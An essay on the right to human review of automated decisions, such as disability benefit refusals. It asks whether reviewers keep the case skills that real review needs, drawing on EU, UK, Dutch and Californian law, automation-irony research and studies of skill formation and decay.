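# Human review rights and the supply of competent human reviewers

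## What does a right to human review promise, and why might it need skilled reviewers?

A right to human review entitles a person to have a human reconsider a decision that a computer system made about them. Governments and companies now use such systems to decide on welfare payments and housing loans, among other things. *The right to human decision*, an analysis of the right's law and ethics, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that endorse the right. It examines three forms of the right: a person may contest an automated decision before a human reviewer, a person may opt out and have a human decide from the start, or the law may keep machines out of certain decisions entirely.

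Only the right to contest lets a machine make the first decision in every case. Opting out and exclusion both leave some ordinary decisions to people, which keeps some of them in practice. Under a right to contest, people may stop deciding ordinary cases altogether. An old worry about automation is that reviewers may then lose the ability to judge the machine's decisions, or never gain it.

### One refused claim, two reviewers

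In an invented case, Joan Pruett, a 54-year-old school cleaner with rheumatoid arthritis, applies for a disability benefit. An AI system reads her form and medical records and refuses the claim. The reasons it gives are that she wrote that she can walk 200 metres, that her clinic notes say "mobilising well", and that she missed two appointments in the spring, which suggests a mild condition. Pruett uses her review right, the legal entitlement to have a human reconsider an automated decision about her. Her file goes to a reviewer, the human who reconsiders the decision and can change it.

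Suppose the reviewer is Brandt, who decided several thousand of these claims before the agency bought the system. She has seen "mobilising well" in hundreds of files and knows that clinicians often mean "better than last time". She also knows that people answer the walking question with the furthest they can walk once on a decent day. The pharmacy record lists two short courses of steroids, and the dates match the missed appointments. Brandt suspects two flares bad enough to keep Pruett from the clinic. She rings Pruett, asks what the day after a shift is like, and allows the claim.

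Suppose the same file goes to Keogh, who joined after the system took over first decisions and has never decided a claim from scratch. He conscientiously checks that the form says 200 metres, that the system quoted the clinic notes accurately, that Pruett missed the appointments and that the system applied the right rule. He also sees the steroid entries on page 31 but doesn't recognise their significance. After forty minutes, he upholds the refusal.

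Keogh had the same papers as Brandt and the same power to change the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, separates three things a person needs to spot a bad output: the relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. Keogh had the information but failed to notice and interpret it, and no extra document in the file would have helped him.

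The example favors Brandt. It assumes that the machine was wrong and that Brandt's experience pointed to the right answer, but experience can also harden into bad habits. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Pruett's case shows how the two would differ, but it doesn't prove that reviewers like Brandt do better overall.

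Her situation is close to current practice, though. Fortune (2024) reported that Nevada planned to have a Google system analyse hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit appeals and recommend approval or denial, with a human making the final decision. The US Social Security Administration uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to batch similar claims for review, according to Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), who attribute such projects to high caseloads and limited resources. Michigan uses an AI "case reader" to help process applications for food aid. The state also tried to automate the review of unemployment cases in 2013, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). In each of these places a human still has a part in the decision, but not all of those humans may resemble Brandt.

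Keogh carried out a nominal review, in which a human signs off but does not, or cannot, form an independent judgment. Public discussion mostly worries about reviewers who do not bother. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses the fear that a lazy appeal referee could rubber-stamp an AI ruling which a court then cannot overturn, because US appeal courts traditionally defer on disputed facts and on whether a witness is believable. The same deference would protect Keogh's honest mistake. What those steroid courses meant is a question of fact, so his reading of them may be final. A stricter manager could correct laziness, but Keogh's mistake did not come from a lack of effort.

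### A person today and a profession over decades

Pruett's chance of a proper review depends on one person's competence on one day. For people in her position to still get one in 2050, there must be an adequate reviewer pool, meaning all the people in a field who could competently review its decisions, including those still in training. An agency can help Pruett by hiring Brandt, a better reviewer, from elsewhere to fill Keogh's position, but this adds nobody to the pool. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026), a conceptual paper on professional expertise, argues that recruitment can redistribute deep expertise but cannot regenerate it on demand.

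The argument that connects Pruett's right with that pool has five steps. It relies on the idea of a routine case, meaning a common, mostly straightforward case of the kind AI takes over first.

1. Review is worth having only if the reviewer can judge the case independently.
2. That ability comes largely from deciding routine cases.
3. AI removes those cases from human hands.
4. The ability then fades in people who had it (skill decay) and does not form in newcomers (failure to acquire skill).
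5. So the right can survive on paper while its substance goes.

Step 1 is a conceptual claim that depends on what review is for, which no experiment will settle. Psyche gives the usual account, in which the right promises a human who can weigh context, respond to new arguments and change their mind where a mechanical process cannot. CCR Voices, a site about communication rights, concludes that the right makes a difference only if the decision-makers are competent. It cites the British postmasters whom courts convicted of fraud because the Horizon accounting system was thought to be incapable of error, while Fujitsu, which built the system, and its client, the Post Office, deliberately concealed its faults. Laws vary in how much competence they require of a reviewer.

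As worded, though, step 1 claims too much. A person may value being heard by another person whatever the outcome. Even Keogh would catch another claimant's records in the file, or a sum that does not add up. Lovett calls this surface validation, which checks that an output is coherent and plausible. Lovett contrasts it with substantive validation, which finds errors in an output that looks plausible and needs deep knowledge of the field. The argument still works if step 1 says only that a large part of review's value lies in substantive checking. For a claimant like Pruett, whose refusal looks plausible but is wrong, all of the value lies there.

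Skill is not enough either. Lovett describes an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023) in which 80.7% of participants detected errors in an AI system's recommendations, yet participants kept following bad advice. Lovett takes this to mean that surface validation worked but substantive validation failed. Participants may instead have deferred to the machine even though they knew better. That would be automation bias, the tendency of people at any skill level to follow a machine's output and miss what it misses. If so, even Brandt might have approved the refusal without questioning it.

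Steps 2, 3 and 4 are empirical. Step 3 is partly true by definition, since routine cases are the sort AI takes first, but how many of them a given agency hands over, and whether its staff keep any, are empirical questions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and AI agents might divide work, supports steps 2 and 3 together by arguing that in many fields people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and that organisations are most likely to give those tasks to AI in the near term. The argument is not backed by measurements, and it will fit some occupations better than others. Lovett similarly says the danger is smaller where formal education can replace experience on the job.

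Keogh reviews refusals all day and may learn from them. But he sees only the refusals that people contest, each with the machine's answer already attached, and he never sees the ordinary grants that would show him what a sound claim looks like. Researchers could test whether he can learn enough from the cases he does see.

Step 4 is the most disputed. Lovett calls the gap between how well people perform with AI and how well they perform without it "empirically established", but says the depletion of a whole profession is predicted and not yet observed. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, are more cautious even about individuals. Their evidence for skill loss is one contested study of colonoscopy, research on pilots, and some small or correlational findings. They weigh it against the record of earlier tools, including reviews of 79 and of 54 classroom studies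 in which calculators improved students' skills. They conclude that the question is open for generative AI, which is the fairer verdict on the evidence they list. The calculator is a loose comparison, though, because it took over the arithmetic and left the student to work out what to calculate, while the system in Pruett's case took over the judgment.

Step 5 follows only if we also assume that nothing else, such as training on old files, replaces the lost practice, and that AI decisions will continue to need human review. Lovett explicitly makes the second assumption a condition of the theory. If machines became fully reliable, a shortage of reviewers would matter much less.

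### Why nobody's right is visibly breached

The loss would happen without any event that a claimant could complain about. Over a decade, Pruett's agency might start by letting the system sort incoming claims, then have it draft decisions in the easiest tenth of them for officials to sign. Because the drafts are good, the agency might come to use them for half of all claims. As junior officials left, it would see no need to replace them, since their work would be gone. At every stage, a person who contested a refusal would get a human reviewer, and for years that reviewer would be someone like Brandt.

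*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the trap in general terms. People who always delegate the same task first lose the skill it requires. There is no sure way to prevent this, because the system that frees up the most human attention usually deserves priority. The paper expresses hope that attention to character and self-reflection might turn the loss of technical skills into a gain in humane ones. A more reflective Keogh might well sense that he was out of his depth, but he still couldn't read page 31.

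A hypothetical example shows how long a shortage could stay hidden. Suppose a country has 900 competent reviewers, evenly spread across thirty-year careers, so 30 retire each year. Contested cases require 200 of them. If no newcomer ever becomes competent, the pool after *t* years is 900 − 30*t*, which stays above 200 for 23 years. Until then, every claimant can get a competent reviewer like Brandt. The shortage begins in the twenty-fourth year, and within about six more years the last person able to teach the work retires. If the 900 also lost skill over time, the shortage would begin sooner. Lovett expects a similar delay in real professions, with the lack of experienced people showing between 2030 and 2045 if organisations began cutting entry-level jobs in 2023.

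Courts can deal better with a defect that somebody can identify. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) recounts how South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting of claims for a social relief grant unconstitutional. The government has appealed. The litigants in that case could challenge a particular system. A claimant whose case went to Keogh could show at most that he got it wrong, and reviewers have always got some cases wrong.

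Cost-cutting also makes it harder to tell why mistakes happen. New Zealand's Public Service Association, in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), says that the welfare ministry is speeding up automated decision-making after losing hundreds of staff, and predicts more mistakes. The association is a union defending its members' jobs, and it is talking about workload more than skill. But if its prediction comes true, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the remaining staff lacked time or ability.

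### From control rooms to AI oversight

The idea behind step 4 comes from industrial psychology. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on the automation of process plants with some examples from the flight deck, describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate whatever they can, leaving operators to do the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

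That remaining work is hard, and the new arrangement takes away the preparation for it. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. People also retrieve knowledge more efficiently when they use it often, and they develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. They mostly forget classroom teaching that comes without practical exercises. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. Bainbridge also reported a concern that monitors who used to run the plants by hand were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. Brandt and Keogh represent those two generations. Bainbridge offered no data on the later one, which had barely begun work in 1983.

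The paper describes another irony, which weakens the case for human review. The plant installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the computer. If the operator's judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis the operator can overrule the computer. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and training reviewers better would not remove the objection.

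Thirty years on, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields that depend on technology and found that systems had become faster and more reliable, but the same ironies remained. In 2026, Gaube and colleagues restated the idea for AI. They call it a central dilemma that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it. Oversight then risks becoming symbolic and creating an illusion of control. They call for deliberate, long-term investment in the overseers' abilities.

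Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that with AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction, "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, the damage comes partly from lack of practice and partly from approving one step after another, which wears down attention. They add that newcomers who learn a task with an agent may never build the basic skills they need to intervene. Some of their evidence is thin. They cite brain-activity measurements from people writing essays with a language model, but Margondai and colleagues treat a 54-person study of that kind as suggestive at most.

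They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the plan is still unfolding. This is a fair reply about agents, but it applies less well to Pruett's case. Keogh has a finished decision with written reasons, and nothing changes while he reads it, so his task is much closer to evaluating search results.

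The operators in Bainbridge's 1983 paper had minutes or seconds to act, and she noted that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A benefits reviewer has days, and the claimant has already challenged the decision. The paper's findings about wandering attention and hurried takeovers therefore apply only weakly to review rights. But its claim that people acquire working knowledge by using it, and that this knowledge fades when they stop, does not depend on time pressure.

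## What do the laws require of the person who reviews?

Most laws on automated decisions describe the human reviewer at least in outline, and Keogh fits the description well. He has the power to change the outcome, understands how the system works, and read the whole file. Few of these laws require him to be able to decide Pruett's claim on his own. None requires anyone to maintain the practice he would need to do so, or to measure his ability over time.

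### The GDPR and its guidelines

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the person consents or a law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, as would be usual for a benefits agency, that law must provide safeguards. Article 22 sets no requirements for the person who intervenes.

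The description of the reviewer comes from guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation that wants to show its decisions are not "solely" automated needs a person with the "authority and competence to change the decision", who considers all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes that passage. When someone requests a review after a decision, the guidelines call for a reviewer with appropriate authority and capability, who also considers anything that person has added.

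The two passages are worded almost alike, but failing to meet them has different consequences. If the human involved in the original decision does not meet the standard, the decision counts as fully automated and Article 22 applies to it, whereas a claimant whose later reviewer does not meet it has had a bad review and may never find out.

Neither passage specifies what the reviewer must be competent at. Competence could mean knowing the system, such as how it weighs a clinic note and where it tends to go wrong. It could also mean knowing the cases, which is how Brandt knew that two courses of steroids meant two bad flares. Keogh knows the system but not the cases.

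### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the organisations that build and use them. It classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The company could meet much of this requirement through good interface design, even if nobody qualified ever oversaw the system.

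Article 26 binds the organisation that uses the system, which in Pruett's case is the benefits agency. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the agency must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define necessary competence. Because Article 14 describes the overseer's task mainly in terms of the system, an agency could argue that a good course on the software is enough. The better reading is that competence includes some knowledge of disability claims, since a person can't interpret a refusal correctly without it, but the text does not settle the point.

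In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, do not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. But they let the Commission limit Article 14 for AI in some regulated products, where the law on those products protects people at least as well.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rules for benefits systems and other listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A system already on the market by then is covered only if someone substantially modifies it, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that already has its system may therefore have more than three and a half years before Article 26 applies to it.

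The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which used to oblige organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Organisations must now take measures to support its development, but they need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden smaller ones. The change would not excuse Keogh's agency, because AI literacy is mostly knowledge of the system and Article 26 still applies to overseers of high-risk systems. But it does show legislators moving away from requiring organisations to bring staff up to a given level.

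### Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026 and let organisations automate more decisions than before. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. People affected can still obtain human intervention and contest the result, but the Act does not specify who should intervene. Ministers may make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful. They could use this power to add a test of skill without a new Act, or to approve minimal review.

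The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already gone further in guidance from 2020. Under that guidance, reviewers need the competence and authority to override the system, and they must weigh its recommendation against all the other information. The rules still apply to a decision that a human has merely "rubber-stamped", as Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

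California's privacy agency has written the most concrete test. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, including those on loans, housing, jobs and healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Human involvement exempts a system from the rules only if the person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business need not offer an opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer, who must meet similar conditions and consider what the consumer submits.

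Those rules cover businesses, so they would not apply to a public benefits agency. If they did, Keogh would have a good case that he met every condition. He could interpret the output, he analysed it against the file for forty minutes and he had the power to reverse it. The rules require him to know how to use the machine's output, but they do not clearly require him to be able to decide the case himself.

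### What the data protection authorities add

AEPD breaks human involvement into four parts, one of which is "competence". It uses the word to mean legal power, in the sense that the organisation has given the person the task of changing the outcome. A prison officer who handles a parole file but can't alter the risk prediction in it has no competence in this sense, however experienced the officer is. If the European guidelines use the word in the same way, their phrase "authority and competence" is nearly redundant.

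AEPD treats skill separately, under preparation and training. The reviewer must be able to evaluate the decision and the factors behind it, and disputing an automated diagnosis requires a health professional from the relevant specialty. Reviewers therefore need to know the cases, a requirement Keogh would struggle to meet. The other two requirements are independence and diligence, which an employer can undermine by discouraging disagreement, and the means to do the job. As an example of inadequate means, AEPD describes an official who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, which is about 21 pages a minute over eight hours.

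In its March 2025 consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, the Dutch authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) expects the reviewer to have the knowledge and skills to make the decision, plus a general understanding of the algorithm. It also suggests that organisations consider whether their reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, the question that separates Brandt from Keogh. If nobody can master both the subject and the technology, it proposes a team.

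The authority published its final guidance in July 2025. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, shows that the guidance, like the draft, is mainly about human involvement before a decision takes effect. According to the draft, the same points also matter for a review after the decision, the kind Pruett asked for, though it was not written for that purpose.

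The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, discusses human oversight at greater length in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It examines assumptions it considers too optimistic, including that operators know what to do and are able to do it. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: the operator needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system and suitable intentions. The list doesn't include skill, but EDPS later writes that overseeing a system that reads MRI scans or scores mortgage applicants might work only if the operator is an expert in radiology or finance.

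EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation, and the Dutch document describes itself as a tool and not a checklist. A claimant could cite either, but neither binds an agency, so an agency may lawfully ignore much of the clearest language about the reviewer's knowledge of the cases.

### How nominal review comes to light

Courts have had to decide when a human's part in a decision is real. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that Article 22 did not apply, because members of a risk team in Kraków had examined the cases and at least two of them had to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not made clear what qualifications or level of knowledge those employees had, and had not shown that they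 influenced the outcome. The court concluded that their part was not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

The ruling helps someone like Pruett because it required the organisation to be able to show what its reviewers knew, and two signatures were not enough. But the court was responding to missing evidence, which an agency with better records could supply. Keogh's agency, for example, could produce his genuine job description and training certificates, and an accurate note of the forty minutes he spent.

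The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result by different reasoning in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. According to AEPD's summary, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation then relies on it decisively. This is true even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan. The test is whether the human made any difference, so it would cover an official who always follows the system. It would be harder to apply to an official who sometimes overrules the system, but in the wrong cases.

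The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, has faced the same demand for proof. It was responding to a concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow when its software selected someone for scrutiny, or that the authority could not yet show that it did. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked in August for a plan under which being selected as a risk would have significant consequences only after such intervention.

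In the United States, journalists exposed nominal review by working out how long it took. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes how the health insurer's software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it, and sent mismatches to company doctors to refuse. Many states require a doctor to make that judgment. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process speeds up payment for routine procedures that patients have already had.

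California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or other health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" to find care medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Unlike the state's privacy rules, the Act plainly requires reviewers to know the cases they decide.

Cigna's doctors were qualified, and many of them could presumably have judged the claims properly with more time. Their speed showed that their review was nominal. Keogh has enough time but lacks the competence to judge his cases, and the usual signs of nominal review would not reveal that. Someone would have to test him on a case with a known answer to discover that his review was nominal.

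### Green's study of 41 policies

Even a perfectly worded requirement would achieve little if people could not do what it asks. Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk-scoring tool, used in criminal justice and child welfare. Green sorted the documents by their central principle. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" oversight.

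Green then compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and when they depart from an algorithm's recommendation they usually make the result worse. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Green also argued that a right to request human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they can ask for it, and that the reviewer is no better at spotting errors than anyone else.

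Green also found that none of the documents asking for meaningful oversight defined it precisely. California's later rules partly address this. Green's larger objection is that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame for errors onto junior staff.

This conclusion seriously challenges the argument for protecting skilled reviewers. If experts oversee algorithms as badly as everyone else, preserving Brandt's skill would do little for Pruett. But in much of the evidence, people are shown a risk score and predict an uncertain event, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Algorithms often do well at predicting from a few recorded facts. Pruett's reviewer had to find out what her condition was at the time, and could phone her to ask. Green also cites an exception, a study of the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania,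 where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The study suggests that some people can catch such errors in some jobs, though Green also cites evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgments worse.

EDPS describes a later experiment that points to a different obstacle. The European Commission's research centre studied 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending and found that they were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which better knowledge of the cases would not correct.

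Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. The EDPS similarly recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, to complement human oversight.

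This would be a real improvement on a sentence requiring competence, because somebody would have to test the reviewers. But both stages come before the agency switches the system on, when the reviewers are people like Brandt who have just spent years deciding claims by hand. They would probably do well, and the agency's evidence would come from the generation of workers that the system is about to replace.

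### No duty to stay in practice

Article 26 can soundly be read to cover lost skill already. It requires overseers who *have* the necessary competence, so an agency is in breach from the day its reviewers lose it. But nothing in the article requires the agency to find out whether they have lost it. The duty to provide training helps only a little. In a 2023 Austrian case cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the court required an organisation to train and instruct its staff not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. Such training makes people more suspicious of the output, but it does not give them experience with thousands of ordinary claims, which is how Brandt learned what to be suspicious of.

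Where a law reserves review for licensed doctors, as California's does for insurance refusals, reviewers must also meet the conditions for keeping a licence, including continuing education. This requires them to keep up their knowledge, but they can do so by taking courses. Reviewers in fields such as benefits administration usually need no licence, so licensing doesn't impose this duty on them.

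The Dutch consultation document comes closest to an exception. It suggests regularly having reviewers make some decisions entirely without the algorithm, planting misleading data or outputs to see whether they notice, giving them feedback on their accuracy and holding refresher courses. These measures would provide some practice and some measurement, but they are voluntary. Their stated purpose is to keep reviewers alert and to check that they are not simply trusting the system. The document does not specify how many such decisions a reviewer should make, and a handful a year would test Keogh without teaching him much. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists training and the monitoring of override rates among the main points of the final version.

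Override rates are easy to collect but are a poor measure of skill. In 95% of cases, Spanish police followed the recommendations of a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, according to an external audit that EDPS cites. That figure could mean the system was usually right or the officers had stopped thinking, and a falling override rate over ten years would be just as ambiguous. Planted cases with known answers are more informative. EDPS gives the example of airport X-ray screening, where software inserts fictional threats into bag images and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. It also calls for standard measures of how well human oversight works, which implies that regulators do not yet have them.

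The finding therefore holds, with the Dutch suggestions as a voluntary exception. Legislators know how to write stricter rules. Pilots and nuclear reactor operators must do a minimum amount of the work within a set period to stay qualified, and German tax law sends a random selection of cases to human officials. The laws on reviewing automated decisions instead require each organisation to find competent people, on the assumption that such people will exist. If by 2050 the only applicants are people like Keogh, an agency subject to Article 26 could not lawfully assign any of them to oversee the system. It would have to stop using the system or break the law, although nobody would have broken any rule by failing to train competent reviewers.

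## How do people learn to judge cases, and how do they lose the ability?

Brandt learned to read pharmacy records by deciding several thousand claims, not by taking a course. Most of the claims were unremarkable, and she learned from them what a normal file looks like for someone with arthritis, including how many clinic visits and which drugs to expect and how people describe a bad morning. Because she saw an unfiltered mix of claims, she also learned how often a missed appointment goes with a flare and how often with a mild condition. She had to decide each claim, so she found out which details change the answer.

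The best-known account of such knowledge is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein. Kahneman had spent his career on experiments that exposed faulty intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition was good. They expected to disagree but found that they both defined skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something from memory, and the memory supplies the answer. By one estimate, chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns this way.

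People who have this skill often can't explain it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular infants, listed the signs they described, and used the list to build a training programme for new nurses. Some of the signs had not appeared in the medical literature.

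An agency could do the same with Brandt before she retires, and Keogh would then know what two courses of steroids might mean. That weakens the claim that reviewers must learn everything from routine cases. But the new nurses still had infants to practise on, and Keogh would have no ordinary claims to practise on, only a list. He may need fewer than the several thousand claims Brandt handled, since a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples.

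### Whether claims work gives usable feedback

According to Kahneman and Klein, experience produces skill only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person can see predict the outcomes that matter, and the person must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also require immediate and accurate feedback, which they say experience can supply only if the task is predictable. Nurses and fire commanders meet these conditions fairly well, but stock pickers do not, however long they have done the job.

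People still become confident when these conditions are not met. One early twentieth-century physician seemed to be able to sense which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and his predictions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease himself.

Legal and administrative work only partly meets the conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by Shanteau that listed court judges among the occupations where experienced people perform poorly, and accountants and insurance analysts among those where they perform well. Some of a benefits official's work is like an insurance analyst's, and some is like a judge's.

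Brandt gets poor formal feedback on her decisions. Hardly anyone appeals against a grant, so if she wrongly allows a claim she will probably never know. Of the people she wrongly refuses, some appeal and others give up, and she can't tell those who give up from people she refused correctly. An appeal result arrives months later, after she has decided hundreds of other claims. It reflects another official's judgment, which may rest on a doctor's letter she never saw. She could believe for twenty years that her refusals were sound, mainly because the people she refused were too ill or too tired to appeal.

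She gets better feedback within each case. She guesses from the steroid entries that Pruett had two flares, rings Pruett, and learns within minutes whether the guess was right. She can also ask for a further medical report. Working out a person's current state of health can therefore meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but predicting whether that person will be back at work in five years probably does not.

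They call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical of professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Brandt may deserve trust when she reads clinic notes but not when she senses that a claimant is lying. She could not tell the difference from her confidence, because people feel equally sure of good and bad intuitions. So the argument's second step, that the ability to judge comes largely from deciding routine cases, holds for the parts of the job where an official soon finds out the truth. In the other parts, the agency would lose less than it thinks if people stopped practising.

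### Learning a task with AI's help

Newcomers like Keogh start work with the machine already in place. The closest experimental evidence on people in their position comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could consult a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

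The engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large given that the two groups worked differently for only half an hour, and the AI group did not finish significantly faster.

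The gap was widest on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill closest to a reviewer's. The typical engineer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical engineer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this difference explains the wider gap. They had not planned to break down the quiz results by type of question, so the finding needs to be replicated.

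Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or repair their code averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on the pattern of use. Those who asked it about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65% and 86%. Each pattern of use included only two to seven people, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who learn better may simply have been more likely to ask good questions.

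One short task leaves most of the question about Keogh open. The quiz came minutes after the work, so it can't show whether the gap would last a month, or whether the AI group would catch up after using Trio in a real job. Nobody's job depended on learning Trio. Anthropic calls the engineers "mostly junior" in its summary, but more than half had coded for at least seven years, so they were mostly experienced people learning one new tool. A newcomer learning a whole occupation might do worse, or might have years to recover. Unlike a benefits official, a programmer also sees an error message within seconds when their code fails.

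Other trials have had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) collects several and reports their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided scores by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes studied 211 participants and found that access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for explanations. Most of that gain remained a week later.

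Together, the trials suggest that AI does not stop people learning as long as they still attempt the work themselves. Keogh never has to attempt a decision himself, so the trials offer little reassurance about his case.

### How fast unused skills fade

Brandt has the opposite problem, since she has the skill and may lose it. The usual reference on skill loss is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 data points from 53 articles that had measured people's performance before and after a period without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports the 1998 findings in detail.

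People lost almost nothing in the first day. After a year or more they had lost 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group at the end of training to about the eighth percentile. Losses were larger for cognitive tasks (1.15) than for physical ones (0.75), and larger when researchers scored accuracy (1.02) than when they scored speed (0.33). Deciding a disability claim is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, so this evidence suggests it is among the skills that fade fastest. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that a later study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues found the same contrast.

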